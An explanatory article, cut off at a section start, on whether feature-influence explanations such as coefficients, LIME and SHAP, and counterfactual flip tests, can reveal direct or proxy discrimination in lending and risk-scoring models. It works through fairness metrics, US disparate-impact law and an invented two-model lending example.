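# Whether explanations of machine learning models reveal unfair treatment of groups

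## What counts as unfair treatment, and what an explanation is

Lenders, employers and courts use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Many of these models are too complex for a person to understand. The field of explainable AI develops software that tries to explain how a model works in general, or why it gave one person a particular result. Researchers have proposed using these explanations to find out whether a model treats some groups, such as women or Black defendants, worse than others. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) describes explanations as an interface through which people can find and fix fairness problems. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) also sees promise in the idea, but notes that critics object to its inconsistent terminology and lack of a standard procedure. The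 terminology matters because a model can be fair in one sense and unfair in another.

### How a model inherits bias from past records

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Its developers train it on past cases rather than writing the sorting rules themselves. Each case has a set of features (income, age, number of earlier convictions) and a label that records the result (repaid or defaulted). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, has one such number, or weight, per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability.

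This procedure does not separate the patterns a lender may properly rely on from those left by past prejudice. If loan officers used to hold one group to a higher standard, and the labels are the officers' decisions, the model that fits the labels best will apply the same higher standard to that group. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) lists 23 kinds of bias, and three of them cover most of what follows. Historical bias occurs when records are accurate but describe an unequal world. Representation bias occurs when the records contain too few members of a group for the model to fit that group well. Measurement bias occurs when the records measure the wrong thing. A model in use also affects the records that train its successor, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

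The COMPAS data, used in much fairness research, are a standard case of measurement bias. COMPAS is commercial software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some US judges consult the scores. The public data set covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, over two years, and includes their age, race, charge and criminal history. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that the software often overestimated the risk of Black defendants. Mehrabi and colleagues point out that COMPAS used defendants' earlier arrests, and those of their friends and family, as measures of risk. Because police watch minority communities more closely, they arrest more people there, and the same conduct can produce a longer record.

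The other data set that recurs in this research is Adult, which comes from a 1994 US census survey of 48,842 people. It has 14 attributes, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. On average, men in the data earn more than women and work more hours a week. Mehrabi and colleagues cite work arguing that the difference in hours justifies part of the difference in pay. Not everyone will accept that, so a dispute about a model can quickly become one about what justifies differences in pay. Papanikou and colleagues mention criticism of the data set as old and poorly suited to fairness research, so they add 2023 census data from California and Louisiana.

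### Direct and indirect discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not discriminate. *Direct discrimination* by a model means using the protected attribute itself to a group's disadvantage. *Indirect discrimination* means disadvantaging the group through other features, usually proxies, which are unprotected features that correlate with a protected one. Mehrabi and colleagues give the example of postcodes in loan applications. A postcode looks neutral, but it carries information about race where people of different races live in different areas.

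Deleting the protected attribute often fails to prevent unfair treatment, because a model can reconstruct the attribute from other features that act as proxies for it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject this remedy, which they call "fairness through unawareness", for that reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Papanikou and colleagues tested it by training a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the Adult data with and without sex as a feature. The share of men predicted to be high earners exceeded the share of women by 16.5 percentage points with sex included and by 15.2 points without it. Marital status and family relationship correlate strongly with sex in these data, and their influence on the predictions grew when sex was removed. In the Louisiana data, deleting sex roughly halved the gap, from 25.6 points to 12.9. Deleting race from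 the Adult data did not reduce the gap between White and Black people, which went from 9.9 points to 10.2.

### An invented lending example

Real data sets make it hard to say what a correct explanation would contain, because nobody knows exactly what the model is doing. The invented example below is small enough to check by hand.

A lender has 80 applicants, 40 from group A and 40 from group B. In each group, 10 people have both a high income and a steady job, 10 have only the income, 10 have only the job, and 10 have neither. Anyone with at least one of these would repay, so the groups are equally creditworthy, with 30 people in each who would repay. The groups differ only in where people live. For each combination of income and job, nine of the 10 people in group B live in the north district of the town, compared with one of the 10 in group A.

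The lender might use either of two models. Each feature counts as 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if not:

$$\text{Model D: score} = 2 \times \text{income} + 2 \times \text{job} - 1 \times \text{group B}$$

$$\text{Model P: score} = 2 \times \text{income} + 2 \times \text{job} - 1 \times \text{north district}$$

Models D and P both approve an applicant who scores 2 or more. Model D discriminates directly, while Model P, which does not take group membership as an input, discriminates through a proxy.

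The penalty changes the decision only for people with exactly one asset. People with both assets score at least 3 even with the penalty, so they always get the loan, and people with neither never do. People with one asset score 2, which is just enough for approval, and the penalty lowers that to 1. Model D therefore refuses all 20 such people in group B and approves all 20 in group A, so it approves 75% of A and 25% of B. Model P refuses the one-asset applicants who live in the north, 18 from B and 2 from A, so it approves 70% of A and 30% of B. Each model refuses 20 people who would have repaid. Without the penalty, either model would make no mistakes and would approve 75% of each group.

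### Measuring unfairness by outcome

Outcome fairness, also called distributive fairness, concerns how decisions or errors are distributed across groups. Its metrics need only three facts about each person: whether the model approves them ($\hat{Y}=1$ if so), whether they merit approval ($Y=1$ if so; in the example, this means they would repay), and their group ($G$).

*Demographic parity* requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

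$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

Model D misses it by 50 percentage points and model P by 40. The *80% ratio* puts the same two rates into a fraction and allows some slack:

$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A)} \geq 0.8$$

Feldman and colleagues brought this test into computer science with *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), adapting a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still uses the same pass mark of 0.80. Model D scores 0.33 and model P scores 0.43.

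Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by approving the good risks in one group and an equal percentage of people at random in the other, which is hardly fair to the second group's good risks. And where the groups really do repay at different rates, parity rules out even a model that predicts every repayment correctly. Their alternative looks at people who merit the favourable decision. *Equal opportunity* requires that such people have the same chance of getting it whichever group they belong to, which means equal true positive rates:

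$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

*Equalized odds* is stricter. It adds the same condition for people who do not merit approval, so that false positive rates must match as well:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Among applicants who would repay, model D approves all of group A and 33% of group B, while model P approves 93% and 40%. Neither model approves anyone who would default, so the false positive rate is zero for both groups. Both models violate equalized odds only because their true positive rates differ between the groups.

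The metrics agree in this example because the two invented groups are equally creditworthy. In real data they often disagree. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) reports that equalized odds and a rival measure, calibration, both figured heavily in the COMPAS investigation. A risk score is calibrated if, among people with a given score, the same share go on to reoffend in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that a score cannot meet both standards except in special cases. Because a model can pass one metric and fail another on the same decisions, there is no single fairness metric for explanations to agree with.

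The *flip test* works differently. It changes only the protected attribute in one person's record and checks whether the decision changes. If $f$ is the model and $x$ stands for the person's other features, the person passes when

$$f(x, G=A) = f(x, G=B)$$

Under model D, 40 of the 80 applicants fail the flip test: everyone with exactly one asset. Under model P nobody can fail, because group membership is not an input. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) calls the flip test "individual fairness". Mehrabi and colleagues use that name for the broader idea that similar people should receive similar predictions. They also describe a related but more demanding test, *counterfactual fairness*, which compares the actual decision with the one the person would have received if they had belonged to the other group. In that case they might well live in a different district. The flip test leaves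 the address unchanged, which is why model P passes.

| | Model D | Model P |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, group A | 30 of 40 (75%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Approved, group B | 10 of 40 (25%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Ratio of approval rates, B to A | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Approved among those who would repay, group A | 30 of 30 (100%) | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Approved among those who would repay, group B | 10 of 30 (33%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
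| Approved among those who would not repay | 0 of 10 in each group | 0 of 10 in each group |
| Applicants who fail the flip test | 40 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

### The trouble with "disparate impact"

Authors in this field use "disparate impact" to mean different things, and a reader who misses the difference can take a result to mean its opposite. In US law, it is a form of indirect discrimination in which a formally neutral rule harms a protected group. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) illustrates it with the Duke Power case. The company required a diploma for promotion, although the diploma had little to do with job performance, and the requirement held back a disproportionate number of Black employees. The Supreme Court found that the requirement violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

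Many computer scientists use "disparate impact" to mean a gap in group rates, especially a ratio below 0.8. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that such a ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a legal finding. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and showing a disparity is only the first step in a case. The defendant can reply that the practice serves a business necessity, and in lending a regulator may ask whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well, as one plainly would in the invented example. A lender can also pass the 0.8 test while refusing one group far more often than another. If it approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, but it refuses members of the second group five times as often.

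Disparate impact has lost legal support in the United States during 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau will no longer use it to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported in April. The law firm Husch Blackwell gives 21 July as the rule's effective date. In October, two organisations sued over the change, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent them. In employment law, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The agency responsible for those guidelines has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House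 for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The ratio remains a usable statistic whatever happens to the rule, but its 0.8 threshold now has less legal support than many papers assume.

Dodge and colleagues use "disparate impact" differently. In their experiment, a case has disparate impact if changing the defendant's race changes the model's prediction, which is a failed flip test. Papanikou and colleagues would call that direct discrimination, or "disparate treatment", and keep "disparate impact" for the indirect kind. The invented Model P has a severe disparate impact by the 80% ratio but none in Dodge and colleagues' sense. It is safer to write "failed flip test" or "gap in approval rates", whichever applies.

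### Why outcomes are not enough

Hardt and colleagues call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the decisions, the true outcomes and the groups. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are all oblivious. Such measures are practical because an outsider can often obtain those three columns of data and nothing more. But Hardt and colleagues prove that there are some differences no oblivious test can detect. Suppose we changed the lending example so that all of group B lived in the north district and nobody from group A did. Models D and P would then make the same decision about every applicant, so every oblivious metric would be the same for both, although only one of them uses group membership.

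Procedural fairness concerns how a model reaches its decisions, including which features it uses. Papanikou and colleagues list considerations that bear on whether a feature is acceptable: whether it reflects a person's own choices, whether it is measured reliably, whether using it invades privacy, and whether it has a causal link to the outcome. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) observe in *GESD* that metrics of outcome fairness offer little help with these questions. Explanations are supposed to fill the gap. Hardt and colleagues were wary of this approach, arguing that looking past the three columns essentially requires subjective interpretation or assumptions about particular features. Their concern is reasonable, because even if an explanation shows that model P penalises the north district, someone has to know who lives there and whether the district has anything to do with repayment to judge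 whether the penalty is unfair.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, uses "procedural bias" to mean unfairness in the explanations themselves, as when the software explains decisions about one group less accurately than decisions about another. A model could have this problem without having an unfair decision procedure, or the reverse.

### What an explanation is

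Some models need no special software. Anyone can read the penalty in model D straight off its formula. For a model that is not readable in itself, developers compute a *post hoc explanation* after training. The main types are these:

- A *feature influence explanation* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output.
- A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the input would have changed the decision.
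- An explanation drawn from the training data justifies a decision by pointing to past people, either to individuals who resemble the applicant (a *case-based explanation*) or to percentages for everyone who shares a characteristic (a *demographic explanation*).
- A *surrogate model* is a simple, readable model that developers fit to imitate the complex one.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *global explanation* describes the whole model, and a *local explanation* accounts for a single decision. The same type of explanation can be global or local. Dodge and colleagues present feature influence globally, as one set of weights for all defendants. Papanikou and colleagues compute it locally, for each person, and then average the numbers within each group to compare men with women. In model D, the penalty is part of the formula for everyone but decisive for only half of the applicants, so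 a global explanation can reveal that the penalty exists without revealing which applicants were denied a loan because of it.

Explanations also differ in whether they describe the decision process or the data. Influence scores and counterfactuals describe how the model turns an input into an output, and a surrogate tries to imitate that process. Case-based and demographic explanations mostly describe the training data. Dodge and colleagues note that case-based explanations are easy to understand and good at justifying a decision, but may not be enough to explain how the model works. Learning that eight in ten similar applicants defaulted may persuade a refused applicant, but it does not show whether the model penalizes applicants for being in group B.

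### Three questions to keep apart

Claims that explanations "reveal" unfairness run together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

If an explanation shows a negative number beside "group B", anyone can recognise it as a sign of unfairness, but a negative number beside "north district" is a sign only to a reader who knows that 36 of the 40 people in group B live there, compared with 4 of the 40 in group A. An explanation can also contain no sign of unfairness, for example if it lists only the three most influential features and the penalty ranks fourth.

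A post hoc explanation is a simplification, and the software that makes it can be wrong, so a sign of unfair treatment in the explanation may not be true of the model. Researchers often measure fidelity, meaning how often or how closely an explanation reproduces the model's own outputs. High fidelity is evidence that an explanation is accurate, but not proof. In the altered town, where district and group coincide perfectly, a surrogate that penalised group B would reproduce every decision of model P while giving a false account of how P works. Papanikou and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can also hide a model's bias by exploiting weaknesses in LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular influence methods.

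Even an accurate explanation with an obvious sign of unfair treatment achieves nothing if the loan officer skims past the sign, or sees it and does not mind. Only experiments with people can show whether readers notice such signs and object to them. Dodge and colleagues found that explicitly stating that race had changed a prediction lowered ratings of fairness mainly among participants who already thought it wrong to use race.

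## Explanations that score the influence of each feature

A feature influence explanation gives each feature a positive number if it raised the model's output for the person in question and a negative number if it lowered it. Three common ways to produce these numbers are reading a linear model's coefficients, running LIME and running SHAP.

The test case is a refused applicant from group B who has a high income, no steady job and a home in the north district. Models D and P both give this applicant a score of 1, one short of approval. Below, "score" means the model's output, and "influence" means the number that an explanation assigns to a feature.

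### Reading a linear model's coefficients

A linear model is a weighted sum of its features, so its weights, also called coefficients, explain it exactly. Model D's weights are +2 for income, +2 for a steady job and −1 for group B. In a logistic regression, the weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds of approval, so if D were one, the −1 would mean that belonging to group B multiplies those odds by about 0.37.

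Coefficients can still mislead. Their size depends on the units of the feature. A lender that records income in dollars gets a coefficient a thousand times smaller than one that records it in thousands of dollars, even though both models make the same decisions. Correlated features cause a worse problem for fairness. In the altered town, where all of group B and nobody from group A lives in the north, a lender could put the whole penalty on group membership, the whole penalty on the district, or half on each, and every applicant's score would stay the same. Technical details unrelated to fairness determine which version training produces. A small coefficient on group B may therefore mean only that the model applies the rest of the penalty through a proxy.

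A coefficient is the same for everyone. To explain one person's result, we compare that person with an average:

$$\text{influence of feature } j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the coefficient, $x_j$ is the person's value and $\mu_j$ is the average value in a comparison group. Half of the 80 applicants have a high income, so our applicant's income has an influence of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = +1. The missing job has an influence of −1, and group membership has an influence of −0.5. Unlike the coefficients, these local influences can't be calculated without comparison data.

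### LIME: a simple model fitted around one person

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It rests on the idea that even a complicated model may behave almost linearly close to one person's record. Papanikou and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the person's record by perturbing its features.
2. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
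3. It runs the model on every copy and notes the output.
4. It fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the weighted copies. The coefficients of that simple model are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model under study, $G$ is the family of simple models, and $\pi_x$ stands for the weights around the person $x$. The loss $L$ measures how badly the simple model $g$ imitates $f$ on the weighted copies, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. If the user asks for only two features, LIME's explanation of model D will omit the group, whose coefficient is the smallest.

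LIME's counterpart to a comparison group is the neighbourhood, meaning the rule for making copies and the rate at which their weights fall with distance. Model D's score is linear everywhere, so LIME returns +2, +2 and −1 whatever the neighbourhood (leaving $\Omega$ aside). The neighbourhood does affect the results for the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Suppose the software gives weight only to the applicant's own record and to copies that differ from it in one feature. For our applicant, the influences are then 0 for income, +1 for a job and −1 for group B. For a member of group B with both assets, the influence of the group is 0. These group influences agree with the flip test, because the penalty changes the decision for our applicant but not for the other person. If the software instead weights all eight combinations of income, job and group equally, the influence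 of group B is −0.5 for every applicant. Both sets of numbers are correct, but only the narrow neighbourhood identifies the people who are refused a loan because of the penalty.

The copies are random, so two runs can give different explanations for the same person. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) compared LIME with SHAP on simulated data and found LIME less stable. LIME was also considerably slower, and the difference in speed grew with the number of people and features.

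### SHAP: dividing up the difference from the average

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", adapts a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's earnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the earnings are the difference between the model's output for a given person and its average output.

The software starts from a blank record and reveals the person's features one at a time. It fills in whatever it has not yet revealed with values from other people, known as the background data, and takes the average output. Whenever revealing a feature moves that average, SHAP credits the feature with the change. The credit can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

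$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $p$ features, and $v(S)$ is the average output when the features in $S$ have the person's own values and the rest come from the background. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $j$. Even the 14 features in the Adult data give 16,384 possible sets $S$, so software usually samples them or uses a shortcut for particular types of model, such as decision trees.

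SHAP's most important property for fairness work is additivity, which game theorists call efficiency. The SHAP values of one person always add up to the difference between that person's output and the background average:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

For a linear model, the usual version of SHAP gives exactly the $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$ of the previous formula. With all 80 applicants as background, the average score under model D is 1.5. Our applicant's SHAP values are +1 for income, −1 for the missing job and −0.5 for group B. Adding them to the average gives the applicant's score, 1.5 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 1. The values for model P are the same, except that the −0.5 is for the north district instead of group B.

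### How the background changes the numbers

Nothing obliges a lender to use all 80 applicants as the background. Here are our applicant's SHAP values under model D for four choices:

| Background | Average score | Income | Job | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 applicants | 1.5 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Group A only | 2.0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Group B only | 1.0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Approved applicants only | 2.75 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

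Each row adds up to 1. A lender that compared members of group B only with each other could send each of them an explanation that doesn't show the penalty, even though every number in it is correct. Anyone who reads a SHAP value as evidence about discrimination needs to know which people were in the background data.

The second choice is how to fill in the missing values. The *marginal* version draws them from the whole background, regardless of the revealed features. The *conditional* version draws them only from people who match the revealed features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP's inventors defined it conditionally, but that the most common software uses the marginal version because it is easier to compute.

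The choice between the marginal and conditional versions matters when we want to separate direct from indirect discrimination. Suppose the lender fed group membership into model P and multiplied it by zero. The marginal version correctly gives group membership an influence of zero. Under the conditional version, knowing that someone belongs to group B makes a northern address more likely, which lowers the expected score before the address is known. Group membership then gets an influence of −0.2 for every member of group B and +0.2 for every member of group A, although P ignores it. Mougan and colleagues quote a description of the marginal version as "true to the model" and the conditional one as "true to the data". Only the marginal version gives usable evidence of direct discrimination. Its drawback is that it runs the model on combinations of features that may not exist, such as members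 of group A in the north of the altered town.

### From individuals to groups

Additivity turns SHAP values into evidence about groups. Average the additivity equation over the members of group A, do the same for group B, and subtract. The background average appears in both equations and cancels:

$$\sum_j \Big( E[\phi_j \mid A] - E[\phi_j \mid B] \Big) = E[f \mid A] - E[f \mid B]$$

The gap between the groups' mean outputs therefore splits exactly into one part per feature. This works only if we explain both groups against the same background data. If we explained each group against its own average, the SHAP values in each group would sum to zero on average, so they would not show the gap.

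Two papers applied this idea in 2020. In *Explaining Quantitative Measures of Fairness*, Lundberg computed SHAP values as usual and then compared their means between groups. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues divided each person's output by the size of that person's group, made the result negative for one of the groups, and calculated Shapley values for this new quantity. Both methods give the same difference in means because Shapley values scale with the output. Begley and colleagues also adapted their method to equalized odds by comparing the groups only among people with the same true label.

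With all 80 applicants as background, the invented lender's two models come out like this:

| Mean SHAP value | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D: income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model D: job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model D: group membership | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Model P: income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model P: job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model P: district | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

SHAP attributes model D's gap of 1.0 entirely to group membership and model P's gap of 0.8 entirely to the district. This is close to the best result an influence explanation can give, because it separates the two kinds of discrimination. An auditor could also identify the district as model P's proxy without knowing where the two groups live, since the comparison needs only each applicant's group and SHAP values.

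Several decisions can spoil the comparison, most commonly dropping the signs. Analysts often average the absolute values to see which features matter most, and this is one of two methods that Papanikou and colleagues apply. Under model P, the district's SHAP value is +0.5 or −0.5 for everybody, so the mean absolute value is 0.5 in both groups and shows no difference between them. The difference in mean absolute values also depends on the background. With group A alone as background, the means are 0.18 for A and 0.82 for B, while the signed difference stays at 0.8. Signed averages can also hide a feature's influence, because positive and negative values cancel within a group. A feature that raised the scores of half of group B by 1 and lowered those of the other half by 1 would average zero for that group.

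The result also depends on whose influences we average. To match demographic parity, Papanikou and colleagues average over only the people the model approves. Under model D, every approved member of group B has both an income and a job. Their mean SHAP value for income is +1, compared with +0.33 for the approved members of group A, and the means for having a job are also +1 and +0.33. These members of group B score higher in total because the lender held them to a higher standard. The penalty is still visible, but an analyst who looked only at the total would see group B doing better.

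### A gap in scores is not a gap in approvals

The decomposition splits up the difference in mean output. If the output is a score, that difference can be far from the difference in approval rates. Cutting model D's penalty from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the gap in mean score to 0.1, but people in group B with one asset still miss the cut-off of 2, so the approval gap remains 50 percentage points. With the original penalty and a cut-off of 1, the score gap is 1.0 but the approval gap is zero.

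Begley and colleagues decompose the gap in mean predicted probability. This equals the gap in approvals only if the lender approves each person at random, with the predicted probability. Lundberg's method works on whatever output the analyst chooses, often the log-odds. An analyst who cares about approvals can run SHAP on the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0. This works well for the two invented models, attributing D's 50-point gap entirely to the group and P's 40-point gap entirely to the district. But the individual values become harder to interpret. Under model D, our refused applicant gets −1/3 for belonging to group B. A member of group B with both assets gets −1/6, even though the penalty did not change the decision for that person.

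### What a decomposed gap can tell an auditor

SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial version of Lundberg's paper, tests the method on 10,000 simulated borrowers. Men and women in the simulation are equally likely to default, so any gap in predicted risk comes from an error the author introduced. When the records understate women's incomes, the model predicts a higher risk for women, and the decomposition attributes the gap to reported income. But the tutorial acknowledges that the result would look the same if women really did earn less, so the decomposition can identify the feature behind a gap without showing whether that feature is misreported or reflects a real difference.

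Errors in the labels are harder to trace. The author next left some of the women's defaults out of the records. At first no gap appeared, because none of the model's features was correlated with sex, so the model could not reproduce the error. Once the author added such a feature, a score for purchases from "brand X", the model used it and a gap in women's favour emerged. The author then introduced an error in women's job histories that offset the first. The overall gap disappeared, but the decomposition still showed two large and opposite contributions. Finally, the author added sex itself to the model. Brand X's contribution shifted to sex while job history's did not change, which suggested that the first came from biased labels and the second from a badly measured feature. The diagnostic is clever, but it requires deliberately building a model that discriminates directly, and a real auditor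 would not know the right answer beforehand.

*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of such methods, objects that splitting a gap by feature ignores causal relations between the features. If living in the north made it harder to get a steady job, part of the job's contribution would be due to the district, and the table would not show it. A small contribution may also be due to chance. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, derive a statistical test for the contributions that takes less computing time than the usual method of repeatedly resampling the data.

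### Can the influences give the group away?

Averages can miss a difference between groups completely. Mougan and colleagues construct a model whose output is one yes-or-no feature minus another. In the first group, the two features are always equal, so the output is always 0. In the second, the output is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both groups have a mean output of 0, and each feature's SHAP values have the same distribution in both. Yet a cut-off of 1 would approve half of the second group and nobody in the first. The difference shows up only if we look at each person's two SHAP values together.

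Mougan and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, *equal treatment*, which requires that a person's full set of SHAP values contain no information about the person's group. To test it, they train a second model, the "inspector", to predict the group from the SHAP values. They train the original model on one part of the data, train the inspector on a second part and evaluate the inspector on a third. They measure its performance by the AUC, the probability that the inspector ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the inspector does no better than chance.

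For model P, the inspector needs only the district's SHAP value. Predicting "group B" whenever that value is negative is correct for 72 of the 80 applicants, or 90%, and the AUC is also 0.90. Model D passes because Mougan and colleagues leave the protected attribute's own SHAP value out of the inspector's inputs, and D's other two values, for income and job, are distributed identically in the two groups. Including the protected attribute's value would let the inspector identify everyone's group however small the penalty was, but leaving it out means the auditor has to check for direct discrimination separately.

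The test can avoid false alarms that arise from looking only for proxies in the data. In a simulation with 10,000 records, Mougan and colleagues included a feature correlated with the protected attribute but irrelevant to the outcome. An inspector given the raw features raised a false alarm, while one given SHAP values performed at chance, because the model had learned not to use the feature.

On US census data, the inspector often found differences between groups that the outputs barely showed. One model predicted whether a person's journey to work took more than 20 minutes. An inspector could not tell Asian from Black people using the predictions alone (AUC 0.50), but it could using the SHAP values (0.68). As a check on a model of income, Mougan and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, and the AUC was 0.50. However, a weak inspector can miss differences. For one model, a decision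 tree reached an AUC of only 0.63, while logistic regression reached 0.82. Logistic regression, their usual choice, would itself fail on their two-feature example, because no weighted sum of the two SHAP values ranks one group above the other.

In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026), one of the test's inventors, argues that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the biases cancel in the outcomes. In Ferrara's view, an inspector that beats chance proves that the model treats the groups differently, even if the outcomes are identical. Begley and colleagues saw such balancing in a model of the Adult data. After they corrected the model for fairness, the effects of sex and family relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and other features.

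That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose the lender using model P gave a bonus of 1 to members of a credit union, and the members were exactly the people who live in the north. The bonus would cancel the penalty for every applicant, but the inspector would still identify the group 90% of the time.

The test also treats legitimate differences as violations. Equal treatment implies demographic parity, because the SHAP values add up to the model's output, and if they contain no information about the group, neither does the output. So Hardt and colleagues' objection that parity can rule out even a perfectly accurate model also applies to equal treatment. In the census data on income, Mougan and colleagues single out education as a highly discriminatory proxy, but education is also an obvious reason why some people earn more than others. A failed test is therefore only a reason to look more closely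 at the features responsible.

### What influence scores cannot reveal

People tend to read a positive influence as a promise that more of the feature would raise the output, and a zero as proof that the model does not respond to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that neither reading is safe in general. Their theorem needs three assumptions:

- The method is *complete*, meaning that the influences add up to the difference from the baseline, and *linear*, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's influence depends on its own function alone. Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. LIME does not.
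- The feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood that interests us.
- The model comes from a family rich enough to behave in any of the ways in question inside the neighbourhood and to bend freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Now take any two ways in which the output might respond to the feature inside the neighbourhood, such as rising and falling. A reader sees only the influences and has to say which behaviour the model has. Let specificity be the reader's worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour, over all models that have it, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then, whatever rule the reader follows,

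$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin would do equally well.

The proof works because a model's behaviour far from the person affects the influence but not the local response. For example, two models might use only income to score an applicant who earns \$50,000, with background data in which everyone earns \$100,000. Both models give the applicant a score of 2 and the background a score of 1, so income has a SHAP value of +1 in both. As income increases from \$50,000, the first model's score rises before dropping to 1, while the second model's score falls from the start. A small raise would therefore help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second, despite the identical SHAP values.

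Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures outside this worst case. Even for a family of very simple curves with one coefficient drawn at random, they calculated that the sign of a feature's influence contradicts the direction of the model's response at least a quarter of the time. They also trained small neural networks on five standard data sets, including one about credit approval, and compared the influences with what happened when they varied each feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and methods based on the model's slope sometimes did much better, but not reliably.

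The theorem does not affect the results for models D and P, because all these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The slope at a person's own value still correctly describes the effect of a tiny change. The group decomposition also still holds, since it is arithmetic and applies to any model, but it does not show what would happen if an applicant's value changed.

For that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose we want to know whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ of the person's value, and the model's slope never exceeds $L$. With $n$ random trials, this approach never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real response with a probability of at least

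$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

It can be expensive. In their example with ten features, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs of the model.

For a protected attribute with two values, the flip test takes only two runs of the model per person, one with each value, so an auditor need not infer the model's response from an influence score. The theorem does not cover such an attribute, which cannot vary continuously. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that the structure of post hoc methods makes them incapable of certifying a fair procedure. This claim is too broad for direct discrimination, because an auditor who can run the model can check every applicant on file. It is more persuasive for proxies, particularly continuous ones such as age or distance from the town centre. An influence score near zero is weak evidence that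 the model ignores such a proxy, and even a complete set of trials would not settle whether the lender should use it.

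## Explanations that say what would have changed the decision

The flip test produces the simplest kind of counterfactual explanation: "Had this applicant belonged to group A, the lender would have approved the loan." Dodge and colleagues showed people statements like this about defendants' race. Such a statement needs no background data, unlike a SHAP value, because it reports what the model returned when somebody changed one entry and reran it.

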